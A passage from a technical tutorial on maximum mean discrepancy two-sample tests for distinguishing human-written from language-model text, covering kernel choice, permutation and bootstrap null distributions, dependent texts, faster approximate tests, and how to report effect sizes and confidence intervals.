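where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio

J = MMD²/τ.

A kernel that doubles the squared MMD but triples its standard deviation is therefore worse. If the squared MMD is 0.01, τ is 0.1 and r is 2, the power is about 62% with 250 texts on each side and over 99% with 1,000.

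The team must not train the network on the texts it later tests. Even if customers had written all 2,000 reviews, a flexible enough network could learn to output 1 for each of the 1,000 labeled human and 0 for each of the 1,000 labeled model. The MMD would then be much larger with the original labels than with shuffled labels and the same network, so the test would wrongly reject. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing a kernel on the test data leads to false rejections far too often. Retraining the network after every shuffle would remove the problem, but a thousand shuffles would require a thousand training runs.

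Liu and colleagues therefore split the data, training the kernel on one part and running an ordinary permutation test on the other. With the reviews, all texts by one customer should go into the same part. The human-against-human control should also exclude any text used to train the kernel.

Splitting the data reduces the test's power. In the example above, testing on 500 texts per side instead of 1,000 lowers power from over 99% to 91%. The main term in the power formula is √n · J, so when half the data goes to training, the kernel needs a ratio J about 41% higher to make up for the loss. The training half must also be large enough, or the network will learn accidental patterns that don't recur. For 1,000 reviews per side, I would start with MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE and train a deep kernel only with several thousand per side.

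Training the kernel on other data avoids splitting the test data. A shop could train it on last year's reviews and an older model's output, and MMD-MP trains one on several language models' text. The test is still valid, but its power depends on whether the differences in the training data resemble those in the test data. Biggs and colleagues instead choose kernels, including deep ones, using the pooled test data without labels.

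Deep kernels are closely related to tests that train a classifier to separate human from model texts and then measure its accuracy on new texts. Liu and colleagues prove that this accuracy test is an MMD test with a very simple kernel, where the MMD is the distance between the accuracy and one half. If the classifier labels 70% of human reviews and 40% of model reviews "human", its accuracy is 65% and the MMD is 0.15. Comparing the two groups' average classifier scores is also an MMD test, with a linear kernel on the score, so a linear kernel can work well if training has first found the right direction. Deep kernels still did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that this is because training a classifier fixes its whole decision function, while training a deep kernel fixes only the features, and the function that separates the groups is then computed from the test data.

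### When a kernel that isn't characteristic does better

A characteristic kernel guarantees that the test can detect any difference in the vectors given enough data, but a kernel without this guarantee can have more power when data is limited. The best evidence comes from *Model Equality Testing*, in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the models Meta released. A company might save money by storing the model's numbers at lower precision (quantization), or add a hidden statistical pattern to its output (a watermark).

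Their kernel compares two texts only if both answer the same prompt, and it is zero otherwise. The squared MMD is then an average of the squared MMDs for each prompt, so variation between prompts doesn't obscure the difference between model and human text. For texts with the same prompt, they compared three similarity measures, all computed directly on the text, without an embedding model.

- The *one-hot kernel* is 1 if the texts are identical and 0 otherwise.
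- The *all-substrings kernel* counts every sequence of tokens that the texts share.
- The *Hamming kernel* counts the positions at which the texts have the same token.

The first two kernels are characteristic for these texts, but the Hamming kernel isn't. Suppose one model writes "good kettle" and "bad toaster" equally often, and another writes "bad kettle" and "good toaster" equally often. The two models never produce the same text, but each word has the same frequency at each position in both models' output, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

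The Hamming kernel had the most power in small samples. Gao and colleagues tested quantized and watermarked versions of five models on sets of 25 prompts, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the Hamming kernel's median power was 77.4%. The one-hot kernel counts only exact repeats, and ten 50-token completions may contain none. The Hamming kernel also counts partial matches, which are much more common, and changes to a model usually alter which tokens appear at which positions.

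The main exception was a model stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. The Hamming test gained power only slowly against this change as samples were added, while other tests could reach full power with enough samples. Results also varied a lot between models. For Llama-3.1 8B, the Hamming test detected 4-bit storage in every trial but 8-bit storage in only 8%, barely above its false-rejection rate of 5%.

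With a kernel based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, the test's power was mostly 11% to 19%. The kernel was exp(−distance), so two completions 30 edits apart had a similarity of about 10⁻¹³. This bandwidth was so narrow that the kernel was almost the one-hot kernel. A wider bandwidth might have done much better, so I don't think the result counts against edit distance itself.

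Then, in the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (services that return a model's output) run by nine companies. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

These comparisons are all between language models from 2024, and the results may not carry over to human text. The prompt-matched kernel needs several texts per prompt from each source, and human text rarely includes ten answers to the same prompt. The Hamming kernel also pads short texts with a special token, so two short customer reviews match wherever both are padded, and the kernel could respond mostly to length.

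When such a test rejects, the provider has not necessarily swapped the model, because a system prompt can also change the text distribution. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints run by resellers failed an identity check. It also reports experiments that added a system prompt to the correct model, as many providers do. Gao and colleagues' Hamming test then wrongly indicated a substitution in 67% of cases. RUT, a newer test that needs the reference model's token probabilities, did so in 53%, although its developers had reported more power than the Hamming test. Both were right to reject as two-sample tests, since the text distributions did differ.

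Wang and colleagues compare models by which software tools they choose instead of what they write. They offer each model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, in 20 situations with 50 samples each. Both their method and the other two tests distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but theirs wrongly indicated a substitution in only 7% of cases with an added system prompt. It again uses the one-hot kernel, which is 1 for the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. Exact matches are common because each situation has only about four to six possible outcomes.

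## Building the null distribution by permutation and bootstrap

An MMD value can't be interpreted on its own, because its typical size under the null hypothesis depends on the number of texts, the kernel and how varied the texts are. Suppose an unbiased squared MMD of 0.002 is five times the typical chance variation in a study with 1,000 texts per side. With 100 per side, chance variation is ten times as large, so 0.002 would be unremarkable. Mukherjee and Chang make the same point about evidence in court, where a score of 0.1 or 100 alone is of little use.

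### Why the usual normal approximation fails

Averages of many independent observations are usually close to normally distributed, with a spread that shrinks like 1/√n. The squared MMD estimate generally behaves this way when the two distributions differ, but not when they are the same, which is the case used to set the cut-off.

To see why, pair up n human and n model texts, and let dᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ) be the difference between the features of the two texts in pair i. The simpler unbiased estimator for equal samples is the average of ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ over all i ≠ j. Hold dᵢ fixed and average over the other pair. The result is

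⟨dᵢ, μ − ν⟩ = w(xᵢ) − w(yᵢ),

where w is the witness function. If the distributions differ, this quantity normally varies from pair to pair, and its average is approximately normal. If they are the same, w is zero everywhere and the quantity vanishes, which leaves only chance similarities between individual pairs. Statisticians call such an estimator *degenerate*.

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, give its variance in a form equivalent to

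4A/n + 2B/(n(n − 1)).

Here A is the variance of w(x) − w(y), and B is the average of ⟨d, d′⟩² for two independent pairs, after subtracting the mean from both d and d′. Under the null hypothesis A is zero, so the standard deviation shrinks like 1/n.

They also show that A can be zero even when the null hypothesis is false, contrary to a common belief. Suppose half of the customers' reviews complain about delivery and half about price, while half of the model's reviews praise the design and half praise the colour. If the kernel is 1 for two reviews of the same kind and 0 otherwise, w is ½ for every customer review and −½ for every model review, so A is zero even though the squared MMD is 1. This can't happen with a Gaussian kernel if the two distributions overlap.

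Under the null hypothesis, n times the estimate converges to

2 Σ λₗ(Zₗ² − 1),

where the Zₗ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zₗ² is a chi-squared variable with mean 1, so subtracting 1 centres it. The weight λₗ is the variance of the texts' features along their l-th principal direction in the RKHS. The weights therefore depend on the distribution of the texts, which the team doesn't know.

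With only two categories, complaints and everything else, there is a single weight, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of complaints. If p is 0.1, the limit is 0.36(Z² − 1), and its 95th percentile is 1.02. With 1,000 reviews per side, the test should reject when the statistic exceeds about 0.00102. If p were 0.5, the cut-off would be 0.00284.

This distribution is lopsided, with about 68% of its values below zero and a long tail above. A test that took its threshold from a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would falsely reject 6.8% of the time at a level of 0.05 and 2% of the time at 0.001. The normal approximation improves when many weights have similar sizes.

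The difference between the two sample mean embeddings is an ordinary average of the dᵢ. *Berry–Esseen bounds and bootstrap approximations for the Hilbert-space norm of U-statistics* (2026) points out that this difference remains non-degenerate under the null hypothesis unless every text has the same features. The unsquared MMD is the length of this difference, and because a length can't be negative, it is still not normal under the null hypothesis.

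For samples of m and n texts, the unbiased estimate behaves like (1/m + 1/n) Σ λₗ(Zₗ² − 1). Since model texts are easy to generate, a team with 1,000 human reviews could generate 10,000 model reviews instead of 1,000, which would lower the cut-off by 45%. Adding more model reviews could bring the reduction close to 50%, but no higher. Using unequal sample sizes raised the test's power in Wei and colleagues' experiments with two sets of small photographs. With eight times as many images from the larger set, the power was 0.82 for a test on equal groups and 0.999 for a test that kept the eight-to-one ratio.

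A team could estimate the weights from the kernel matrix and simulate the sum. Fitting a gamma distribution is faster. *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) describes this approximation as usually working well but having no guarantee, even in large samples. Shuffling the labels does not require the weights.

### Shuffling labels on one kernel matrix

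The expensive part of the calculation happens only once.

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of the m + n texts and store the values in a matrix K. If the bandwidth comes from the data, use the pooled texts.
2. Give each human text the weight s = 1/m and each model text the weight s = −1/n. The biased squared MMD is the sum of sᵢsⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j.
3. Shuffle the weights among the texts and compute the sum again. Repeat this R times, with the same K.
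4. Let b be the number of shuffles whose value is at least as large as the real one.
5. The p-value is (1 + b)/(R + 1).

With groups of equal size and a Gaussian kernel, the biased and unbiased estimators give the same p-value. Shuffling doesn't change the sum of all pairwise similarities, and both estimators increase with the part of that sum that falls within groups, so they rank the shuffles in the same order.

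In the earlier example, with human texts at 0 and 1 and model texts at 1 and 2, there are three ways to split the four texts into two pairs. Two of them, including the real one, put one of the texts at 1 in each group and give an unbiased estimate of −0.141. The third puts both texts at 1 in the same group and gives 0.283. Every split gives an estimate at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 1. The three estimates average to zero, as the unbiased estimate always does over all possible splits.

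### Why the p-value is exact

Under the null hypothesis, all the texts are independent draws from one distribution, so every ordering of them is equally likely. This property is called exchangeability, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats permutation tests as tests of it.

The test ranks the real value among, say, 999 shuffled values from largest to smallest. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 5% chance of being in the top 50, which is when the p-value is at most 0.05. Ties can only make false rejections rarer. The argument holds for any kernel, sample size or number of shuffles, although a test with few shuffles has less power.

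The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against omitting it and reporting b/R. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, a test based on b/R would falsely reject 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles, the error is negligible for a single test but serious for many. If a team tests 200 prompts with a Bonferroni correction, it rejects only when a p-value is at most 0.00025. b/R meets that threshold only when b is zero, which happens about once in 1,001 tests under the null hypothesis, so the chance of at least one false rejection among 200 independent tests is about 18%. With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 shuffles is about 0.001, and the team needs at least 3,999 shuffles per prompt to reject at all.

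Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the permutation test is valid if the allowed shuffles form a group, meaning that undoing an allowed shuffle, or doing two in a row, gives another allowed shuffle. They cite earlier work on "balanced" shuffles, which always exchange exactly half of each sample. These don't form a group, and the test rejects too often when it uses them. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a correction for sets of shuffles that don't form a group, by measuring each shuffle relative to a randomly chosen one instead of the original order.

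Random shuffling also makes the p-value slightly random. If the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.05, estimates from 999 shuffles have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so one run might give 0.043 and another 0.057. With 9,999 shuffles, the standard deviation is about 0.002. The team should choose the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance so it isn't tempted to rerun a borderline test.

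### The smallest p-value a small sample can give

With n texts on each side, there are C(2n, n) ways to choose which n texts get the label "human". Swapping the two labels leaves the MMD unchanged, so each MMD value appears at least twice. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/C(2n, n), even if the real split gives the largest value.

| Texts per side | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value |
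|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |

With three texts per side, a permutation test at the 0.05 level can never reject the null hypothesis, however different the texts are. When the groups are unequal in size, the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(m + n, m), because swapping the labels would change the group sizes and so can't produce a second split with the same statistic. Three human texts and 20 model texts can therefore give a p-value as low as about 0.0006, although three texts can't represent human writing very well. With R random shuffles, the p-value also can't fall below 1/(R + 1).

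This limit helps explain a result in Mukherjee and Chang's study of handwritten digits. At a level of 0.01 and with 500 shuffles, their test had over 95% power with six images per digit for every pair of digits they plotted, including pairs that look alike. With four images, no test of this kind can reject at that level. With five, some of the 500 shuffles will reproduce the real split by chance, so the test can reject at most about 64% of the time, even if the two digits are perfectly separated. With six, that maximum is over 99%. The sudden rise in power comes partly from the number of possible labellings, so it doesn't show that six examples are enough to detect subtler differences.

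### Resampling with replacement

A bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling or reweighting the data. Some papers in this field, such as *B-tests* (Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko, 2013), instead use "bootstrap" to mean label shuffling.

The closest alternative to shuffling is to draw both groups with replacement from the pooled texts. This treats the pool as if it were the common distribution, which is only approximately true, so the p-value isn't exact. The same text can also be drawn more than once, and two copies form a *self-pair* with a Gaussian similarity of 1. The unbiased estimator leaves out each draw's similarity to itself, but it still includes self-pairs unless the program tracks which draws are copies and excludes those pairs.

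When the bootstrap draws both groups from the pool, duplicate texts are equally likely within and across groups, so they add variation but no bias on average. Suppose each side has 50 texts, and the similarities between different texts average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.03 after centring. Any two draws have a 1% chance of being the same text, which gives a similarity of 1. These rare values are so far from the others that they make the null distribution about 1.7 times too wide, and the test then misses real differences. Shuffling avoids this problem because it uses every text exactly once.

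Resampling human texts only from human texts, and model texts only from model texts, preserves any difference between the groups. It therefore estimates how much the MMD would vary around its current value, not how much it would vary if the two distributions were the same. If the biased squared MMD is 0.10, the resampled values will centre slightly above 0.10, and using them as a null distribution would give a p-value above one half. Checking whether the interval of resampled values excludes zero doesn't work either, because the biased estimate is practically always positive.

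Resampling within each group is useful for describing uncertainty once the distributions clearly differ, and a variant can test against a non-zero margin. Liu and Gandy explain that the right bootstrap depends on whether the statistic is degenerate. A method that works when the distributions clearly differ can therefore fail when they are the same.

### Random weights

The *wild bootstrap* keeps every text in place and multiplies its contribution by a random number. For n pairs of human and model texts, each repetition computes

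(1/n²) Σ WᵢWⱼ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩,

where the weights W have mean 0 and variance 1. In the simplest version, each weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A weight of −1 reverses dᵢ, which is the same as exchanging the labels "human" and "model" within pair i. This version is therefore the swapping test for paired designs, such as reviews and their paraphrases, and it is exact for the same reason as ordinary shuffling.

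For unpaired samples, the pairing is arbitrary, and exchanging texts only within pairs limits the possible labellings. With n texts per side, only 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of exchanges are distinct, so with six texts per side the smallest p-value is 0.031, compared with 0.0022 when the pooled texts are permuted freely. Normally distributed weights remove this limit, but the p-value is then accurate only for large samples.

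*Multinomial* weights come from drawing n pairs with replacement and counting the number of times, Mᵢ, that pair i appears. Using Mᵢ − 1 as the weight gives the squared distance between the resampled average of the dᵢ and the original average. Subtracting 1 removes the observed difference and leaves only the chance variation around it, which is the variation that the null distribution should describe. Forgetting to subtract 1 is an easy mistake that makes the test almost useless, because using Mᵢ directly repeats within-group resampling and keeps the observed difference. Even with the correct weights, the method assumes independent pairs and a large sample.

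*A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) calls the wild bootstrap the standard approach for kernel tests, while Wei and colleagues say researchers now usually use permutation to set the cut-off for two-sample tests. For independent texts, permutation is the safer default because it is exact and doesn't require paired texts.

### Fresh draws and human-only samples

If a team can sample a source at will, it can generate the null distribution directly. Suppose the team wants to know whether a company is serving a particular open model that the team can run itself. It generates two new samples from that model with the same prompts, settings and sizes as in the real comparison, computes their MMD, and repeats this many times. Hemerik and Goeman call this a *Monte Carlo test*. The resulting MMD values are independent draws from the null distribution, whereas shuffles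 all reuse the same texts. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffles.

This also works for comparing human and model texts. If the null hypothesis is true, human texts have the model's distribution, so distances between two model samples show what chance would produce. The team must generate both samples anew each time. If it keeps the human reviews fixed and only generates new model reviews, the real distance has the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the test rejects about 5% of the time however much the model differs from people. The method also fails if the provider updates the model between the original sample and the new ones.

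People can't write thousands of fresh samples on request, but a team with a large archive of human texts can repeatedly draw two disjoint sets from it and compare them. The archive must represent the same population as the human sample in the main test. The two sets must also match the main test's sample sizes, m and n, because the cut-off is proportional to 1/m + 1/n.

A team with 1,000 human reviews might split them into halves and use the distances between halves to set the cut-off for comparing 1,000 human reviews with 1,000 model reviews. That cut-off is twice as high as it should be. In the two-category example, the false-rejection rate falls from 5% to about 1%, and the test loses power. With control samples of 2,000 per side, the cut-off is half as high as it should be, and the false-rejection rate rises to 12%. For the unbiased estimate, multiplying the cut-off by the comparison's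 value of 1/m + 1/n divided by the control's value approximately corrects the error.

Repeated subsamples from one archive share many texts, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent checks. If the archive is unusual, all of the subsamples will reflect that.

### Texts that depend on one another

When each author contributed several texts, the team has to shuffle the texts in blocks, with one block per author, or one per thread if users reply to one another. These shuffles form a group, so Hemerik and Goeman's proof applies, provided the authors or threads are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

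Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the writing. If some customers contributed 300 reviews each while every simulated customer wrote 20, real and simulated customers are not exchangeable, even if the model's reviews match human reviews perfectly. The simplest solution is to take the same number of texts from each author. The smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of authors. With four authors per side, it is 0.029, however many reviews each wrote.

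This test can also take much less computation. With 250 people and 250 simulated users who wrote 20 posts each, the team can first add up the similarities between posts for every pair of authors. Each shuffle then needs a 500-by-500 matrix instead of a 10,000-by-10,000 one. If each prompt has several independent human and model answers, the team can instead shuffle labels within each prompt, which keeps the mix of prompts the same in both groups.

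Some texts form one long sequence with no obvious units to shuffle, such as a user's posts over several years or a model's output in a continuing conversation. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, extend the wild bootstrap to such data by making the weights change gradually along the sequence:

Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) εₜ,

where the εₜ are independent standard normal variables. If ℓ is 20, neighbouring posts have weights with a correlation of 0.95, while posts 100 steps apart have almost unrelated weights. Nearby posts therefore keep much of their dependence in each repetition. When the two sequences have different lengths, each gets its own set of weights.

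Chwialkowski and colleagues tested the method on pairs of sequences with the same distribution, so a test at the 0.05 level should have rejected about 5% of the time. Some sequences came from a Gibbs sampler, a simulation method in which each draw depends on the one before. The others were synthetic sounds that changed slowly over time.

| Data | Shuffling | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws against Gibbs draws | 52.8% | 5.2% |
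| Gibbs draws against Gibbs draws | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 observations | 99.5% | 11.4% |

Shuffling was almost useless for these sequences. The wild bootstrap was far better, but its false-rejection rate for the sounds was still more than twice the intended level. The results for the sounds use bootstrap weights with their average subtracted. Subtracting the average usually gives the test more power, because an actual difference between the sequences no longer inflates the null distribution. But for the Gibbs data, it raised the false-rejection rate to 10% or more.

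The wild bootstrap for sequences assumes that the distribution stays the same over time and that dependence fades with distance. A forum whose topics change completely during an election violates the first assumption. If ℓ is too small, the method resembles shuffling single posts, and if ℓ is close to the length of the sequence, nearly all the weights move together and the repetitions provide little information.

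### Cheaper tests and the power they lose

The number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of texts. A test on 1,000 texts per side needs a matrix with four million entries, which any laptop can handle. With 10,000 per side, the matrix has 400 million entries and takes up 1.6 gigabytes in single precision. With 100,000, it takes up 160 gigabytes, and each of the thousand or so shuffles has to go through the whole matrix.

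A *block test* divides the data into blocks of B texts per side, computes the unbiased squared MMD within each block, and averages the results. The blocks are independent, so the average is approximately normal when there are many of them, and the test needs no shuffling. However, the average is noisier than the full estimate because the test never compares texts in different blocks. With n texts per side, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(n/B) times that of the full estimate, or 5.6 times for 1,000 texts per side and blocks of 32.

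Zaremba and colleagues compared tests on two artificial distributions that differ only at a small scale, using a kernel with a suitable bandwidth. They measured how many observations from each distribution the different tests needed to keep the rates of false rejections and missed differences both at 5%.

| Test | Observations needed | Seconds for 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 2 | 26,400 | 0.001 |
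| Blocks of 8 | 3,850 | 0.004 |
| Blocks of √n | 886 | 0.06 |
| Full MMD, gamma curve | 183 | 0.27 |
| Full MMD, 1,000 shuffles | 190 | 129 |

Computers are faster now, but the tests still need as many observations as before. A team with 1,000 human reviews can't use a test that needs more than four times as much data. A block test makes sense when human and model texts are both plentiful and computing time is short.

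The normal approximation also needs many blocks. In a comparison of two songs with blocks of size √n, one version of the block test falsely rejected only 0.6% of the time at a level of 0.05. It missed the difference in 60% of trials, while the full test missed it in none. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the low false-rejection rate to the skewed distribution of the block values. When a test estimates its spread from the blocks themselves, an unusually large block value raises the estimated spread along with the average, which can make false rejections too rare.

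Two newer tests also avoid shuffling but compare more of the texts with one another. The first, from *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), splits each sample in half, computes the difference between the two samples' mean embeddings in each half, and takes the inner product of the two differences. If the distributions are the same, the differences point in unrelated directions, and the standardised inner product is approximately normal. Simulations with 10 and 100 dimensions gave no evidence against normality.

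*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* avoids splitting the sample. Its test goes through the pairs in order, estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs, and evaluates it on the next pair. Under the null hypothesis, each term has mean zero given the earlier pairs, so the terms are martingale differences. Their sum divided by its estimated standard deviation is then approximately standard normal, and the test rejects at level 0.05 when this ratio exceeds 1.645.

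The martingale test still computes all the similarities, but it passes through them only once instead of once per shuffle. It gives more weight to comparisons among the early texts, which reduces its power somewhat. For 1,000 texts per side, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about 1.7 times that of the full estimate, compared with 5.6 times for blocks of 32. The paper describes the loss of power as minor in large samples. The result also depends on the order of the texts, so the team should fix a random order before running the test.

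With up to about 10,000 texts per side, there is little reason to use these shortcuts. The kernel matrix fits in memory, a thousand shuffles take minutes at most, and the permutation test has an exact false-rejection guarantee that the faster tests lack.

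## Why large samples almost always reject, and what to report

A permutation test keeps the rate of false rejections at the chosen level for any sample size. But a language model's texts almost never have exactly the same distribution as human texts, so a rejection is almost always correct. Whether the test detects the difference depends on the size of the difference and the number of texts sampled.

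### How quickly the evidence grows

Suppose first that both sources have the same distribution and that the team has n texts from each. The chance variation of the unbiased squared MMD is easiest to calculate with the *centred kernel*,

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − μ(x) − μ(x′) + K,

where μ(x) is the average similarity of x to a random text and K is the average similarity between two random texts. The value of c is high when two texts are more alike than their similarity to other texts would suggest, as with two complaints about the same courier.

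Using c in place of k leaves the estimate unchanged, because the extra terms cancel between the averages. It also makes the values for different pairs uncorrelated, even when the pairs share a text, since c averages zero over either of its texts. The variances therefore simply add up. With v for E[c²], they are:

- about 2v/n² for the average within the human sample, which has n(n − 1)/2 different pairs
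- about 2v/n² for the average within the model sample
- 4v/n² for the average across the samples, which has n² pairs and counts twice in the formula (doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four).

The total variance is 8v/n², so the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about √(8·E[c²])/n. The standard deviation shrinks like 1/n because the number of pairs grows like n². *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives a formula with the same weights of 2, 2 and 4 that also covers unequal sample sizes.

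Suppose that c has a root-mean-square value of 0.05 and that the true squared MMD between the model's text and the customers' text is 0.001. Then the null standard deviation is √8 × 0.05/n ≈ 0.141/n.

| Texts per side | Null standard deviation | True squared MMD, in null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.000014 | 71 |

At a level of 0.05, the test rejects when the estimate exceeds roughly 1.6 to 2 null standard deviations. The model's text differs from the customers' text by the same amount in every row, but larger samples give stronger evidence of that difference.

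Wei and colleagues state that whenever the two mean embeddings differ, the test will eventually reject as n increases. A model that does not exactly match its human source will therefore fail once the sample is large enough, provided the embedding and kernel preserve some of the difference. Many pairs of human sources would also fail, such as one shop's reviews from January and from June. Random halves of one set of reviews would not, because the null hypothesis is true for them.

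The p-value therefore depends partly on how many texts the team's budget allows. With 10,000 texts per side, a model with a squared MMD of 0.001 lies 71 null standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 per side, a model with a squared MMD of 0.005 lies only 35 from zero. With 999 shuffles, both tests would probably give the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, so the p-values would not show which model is further from human text, or even which test gave stronger evidence of a difference.

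### The objection to p-values, and the reply

Statisticians have long made this objection to tests of exact equality. Liu and Gandy quote a textbook in which Härdle and Simar write that a very large sample would "invariably produce statistically significant lack of fit". Lin, Lucas and Shmueli made the same case about regression studies in *Too Big to Fail* (2013). In very large samples p-values fall quickly towards zero, so researchers who rely on them alone can claim support for effects of no practical importance.

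Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, defend testing because a p-value helps judge whether the data show any difference at all, which a distance alone does not. Earlier studies had measured distances between the survey answers of people and models, but had no baseline for judging which distances were large. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 498 contentious survey questions as a member of various demographic groups. Permutation tests rejected equality for at least 75% of the questions in every group.

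That result shows widespread differences, but the share of rejected questions doesn't measure their size. Suppose 50% of people and 52% of simulated people agree with a statement. With 1,000 answers from each side, this gap is less than one standard error. With 10,000, it is 2.8 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.005. A demographic group with more respondents can therefore have more rejections even if the model matches it as well as it matches smaller groups. Hong and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein distance was larger for questions on which people disagreed more, which doesn't depend on statistical significance.

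Exact equality is sometimes a realistic hypothesis. If a company says it serves a particular open model unchanged, its output should have that model's distribution, and even a small difference would contradict the claim. Nobody expects a model's text to match that of a shop's customers so closely. In that comparison, the p-value is a check that the distance isn't just noise, and the team still has to report how large the distance is.

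### A confidence interval for the squared MMD

The team should report the unbiased squared MMD with a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. When a difference exists, the estimate has additional error because some texts show the difference more strongly than others, and a sample may contain too many or too few of them. This added error shrinks only like 1/√n.

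The kernel matrix already contains what the team needs.

1. For each human text, take its average similarity to the other human texts minus its average similarity to the model texts. This is the estimated witness function at that text.
2. Do the same for each model text, again subtracting its similarity to model texts from its similarity to human texts and leaving out its similarity to itself.
3. Calculate the variance of these values among the human texts, s², and among the model texts, t².
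4. The standard error is approximately 2√(s²/m + t²/n), for m human and n model texts. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Suppose the true witness values in the example have a standard deviation of 0.0045 within each source. The table includes both parts of the error, one that shrinks like 1/√n and one from chance similarities that shrinks like 1/n.

| Texts per side | Standard error | 95% interval if the estimate is 0.001 |
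|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | −0.0027 to 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00043 | 0.0002 to 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00075 to 0.00125 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 texts makes the interval about a third as wide, but the estimate stays near 0.001. Readers can see that the larger study measured the difference more precisely but did not find a larger one.

*Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland and Deka, 2019) gives more exact formulas for the variance. Its 2022 revision corrects the coefficient of a leading term, so a team using older code should check which version the code follows.

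This interval is unreliable when the true MMD is close to zero, because the estimate is then no longer approximately normal. Liu and Gandy add that a common estimate of its variance can be too low. A more cautious interval uses the unsquared MMD. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the sample mean embeddings differs from the true MMD by at most the norm of the error in their difference. A bootstrap with centred weights estimates the 95th percentile of that norm, and the interval is the sample distance plus or minus this percentile. *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity* (2026) builds an interval this way for another RKHS norm, along with a narrower one for true values above zero.

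This caution makes the interval much wider. With 1,000 texts per side and an average similarity of 0.5, the biased MMD in the example would be about 0.045 and the 95th percentile about 0.035. Squaring the endpoints gives an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0064, while the normal approximation gives 0.0002 to 0.0018. *Berry–Esseen bounds and bootstrap approximations for the Hilbert-space norm of U-statistics* proves that several bootstraps work for lengths of this kind. But its bound on the error of the underlying Gaussian approximation shrinks only like n^(−1/8), which is too slow to guarantee much accuracy with 1,000 texts.

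### Mistakes with intervals

Resampling each group with replacement is another way to get an interval, but it duplicates some texts, which shifts the interval upward. *Open CDLM* gives a formula for the effect of duplicating texts. If a sample has 1,000 texts with an average similarity of 0.5, including each text twice raises the unbiased squared MMD by 0.00025. Resampling both groups at random has a larger effect, about the same size as the bias of the biased estimator. Here the effect is 0.001, as large as the difference, so the resampled values would centre on 0.002. The team should subtract this 0.001 from the resampled values before reading off the interval.

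*M3-Score* (2026), a method for evaluating generated radiology images, reports a permutation p-value, a bootstrap interval from 500 resamples, and the distance in null standard deviations. It explains that the interval describes the precision of the estimate and isn't a test against zero. Each patient contributes one image, so resampling images is the same as resampling patients. A team with several reviews per customer would need to resample customers rather than individual reviews.

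The distance in null standard deviations depends on sample size, so it doesn't measure effect size, though it can look as if it does because it has no units. In the example, it rises from 7 to 71 when the team collects ten times as many texts. Readers can use it to compare the evidence from two studies, but they can use it to compare models only if the studies have the same sample sizes and similar chance variation.

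*Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025), an earlier paper by Mukherjee and Chang, instead uses "confidence interval" to mean the range of MMD values that are plausible under the null hypothesis. With 1,000 texts per side, this range would be roughly −0.0003 to 0.0003 in the example. An estimate within it would be unremarkable if the model matched the customers, but it is not a range of plausible values for the model's actual distance from them.

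### Human texts as a scale

A squared MMD of 0.001 means little to most readers, even when it is estimated precisely. Dividing it by 2, an upper limit for a Gaussian kernel, doesn't help, because collections of real texts usually fall far below that limit. In *Open CDLM*, 1,024 copies of one passage had a squared MMD of only 1.02 from ordinary web text.

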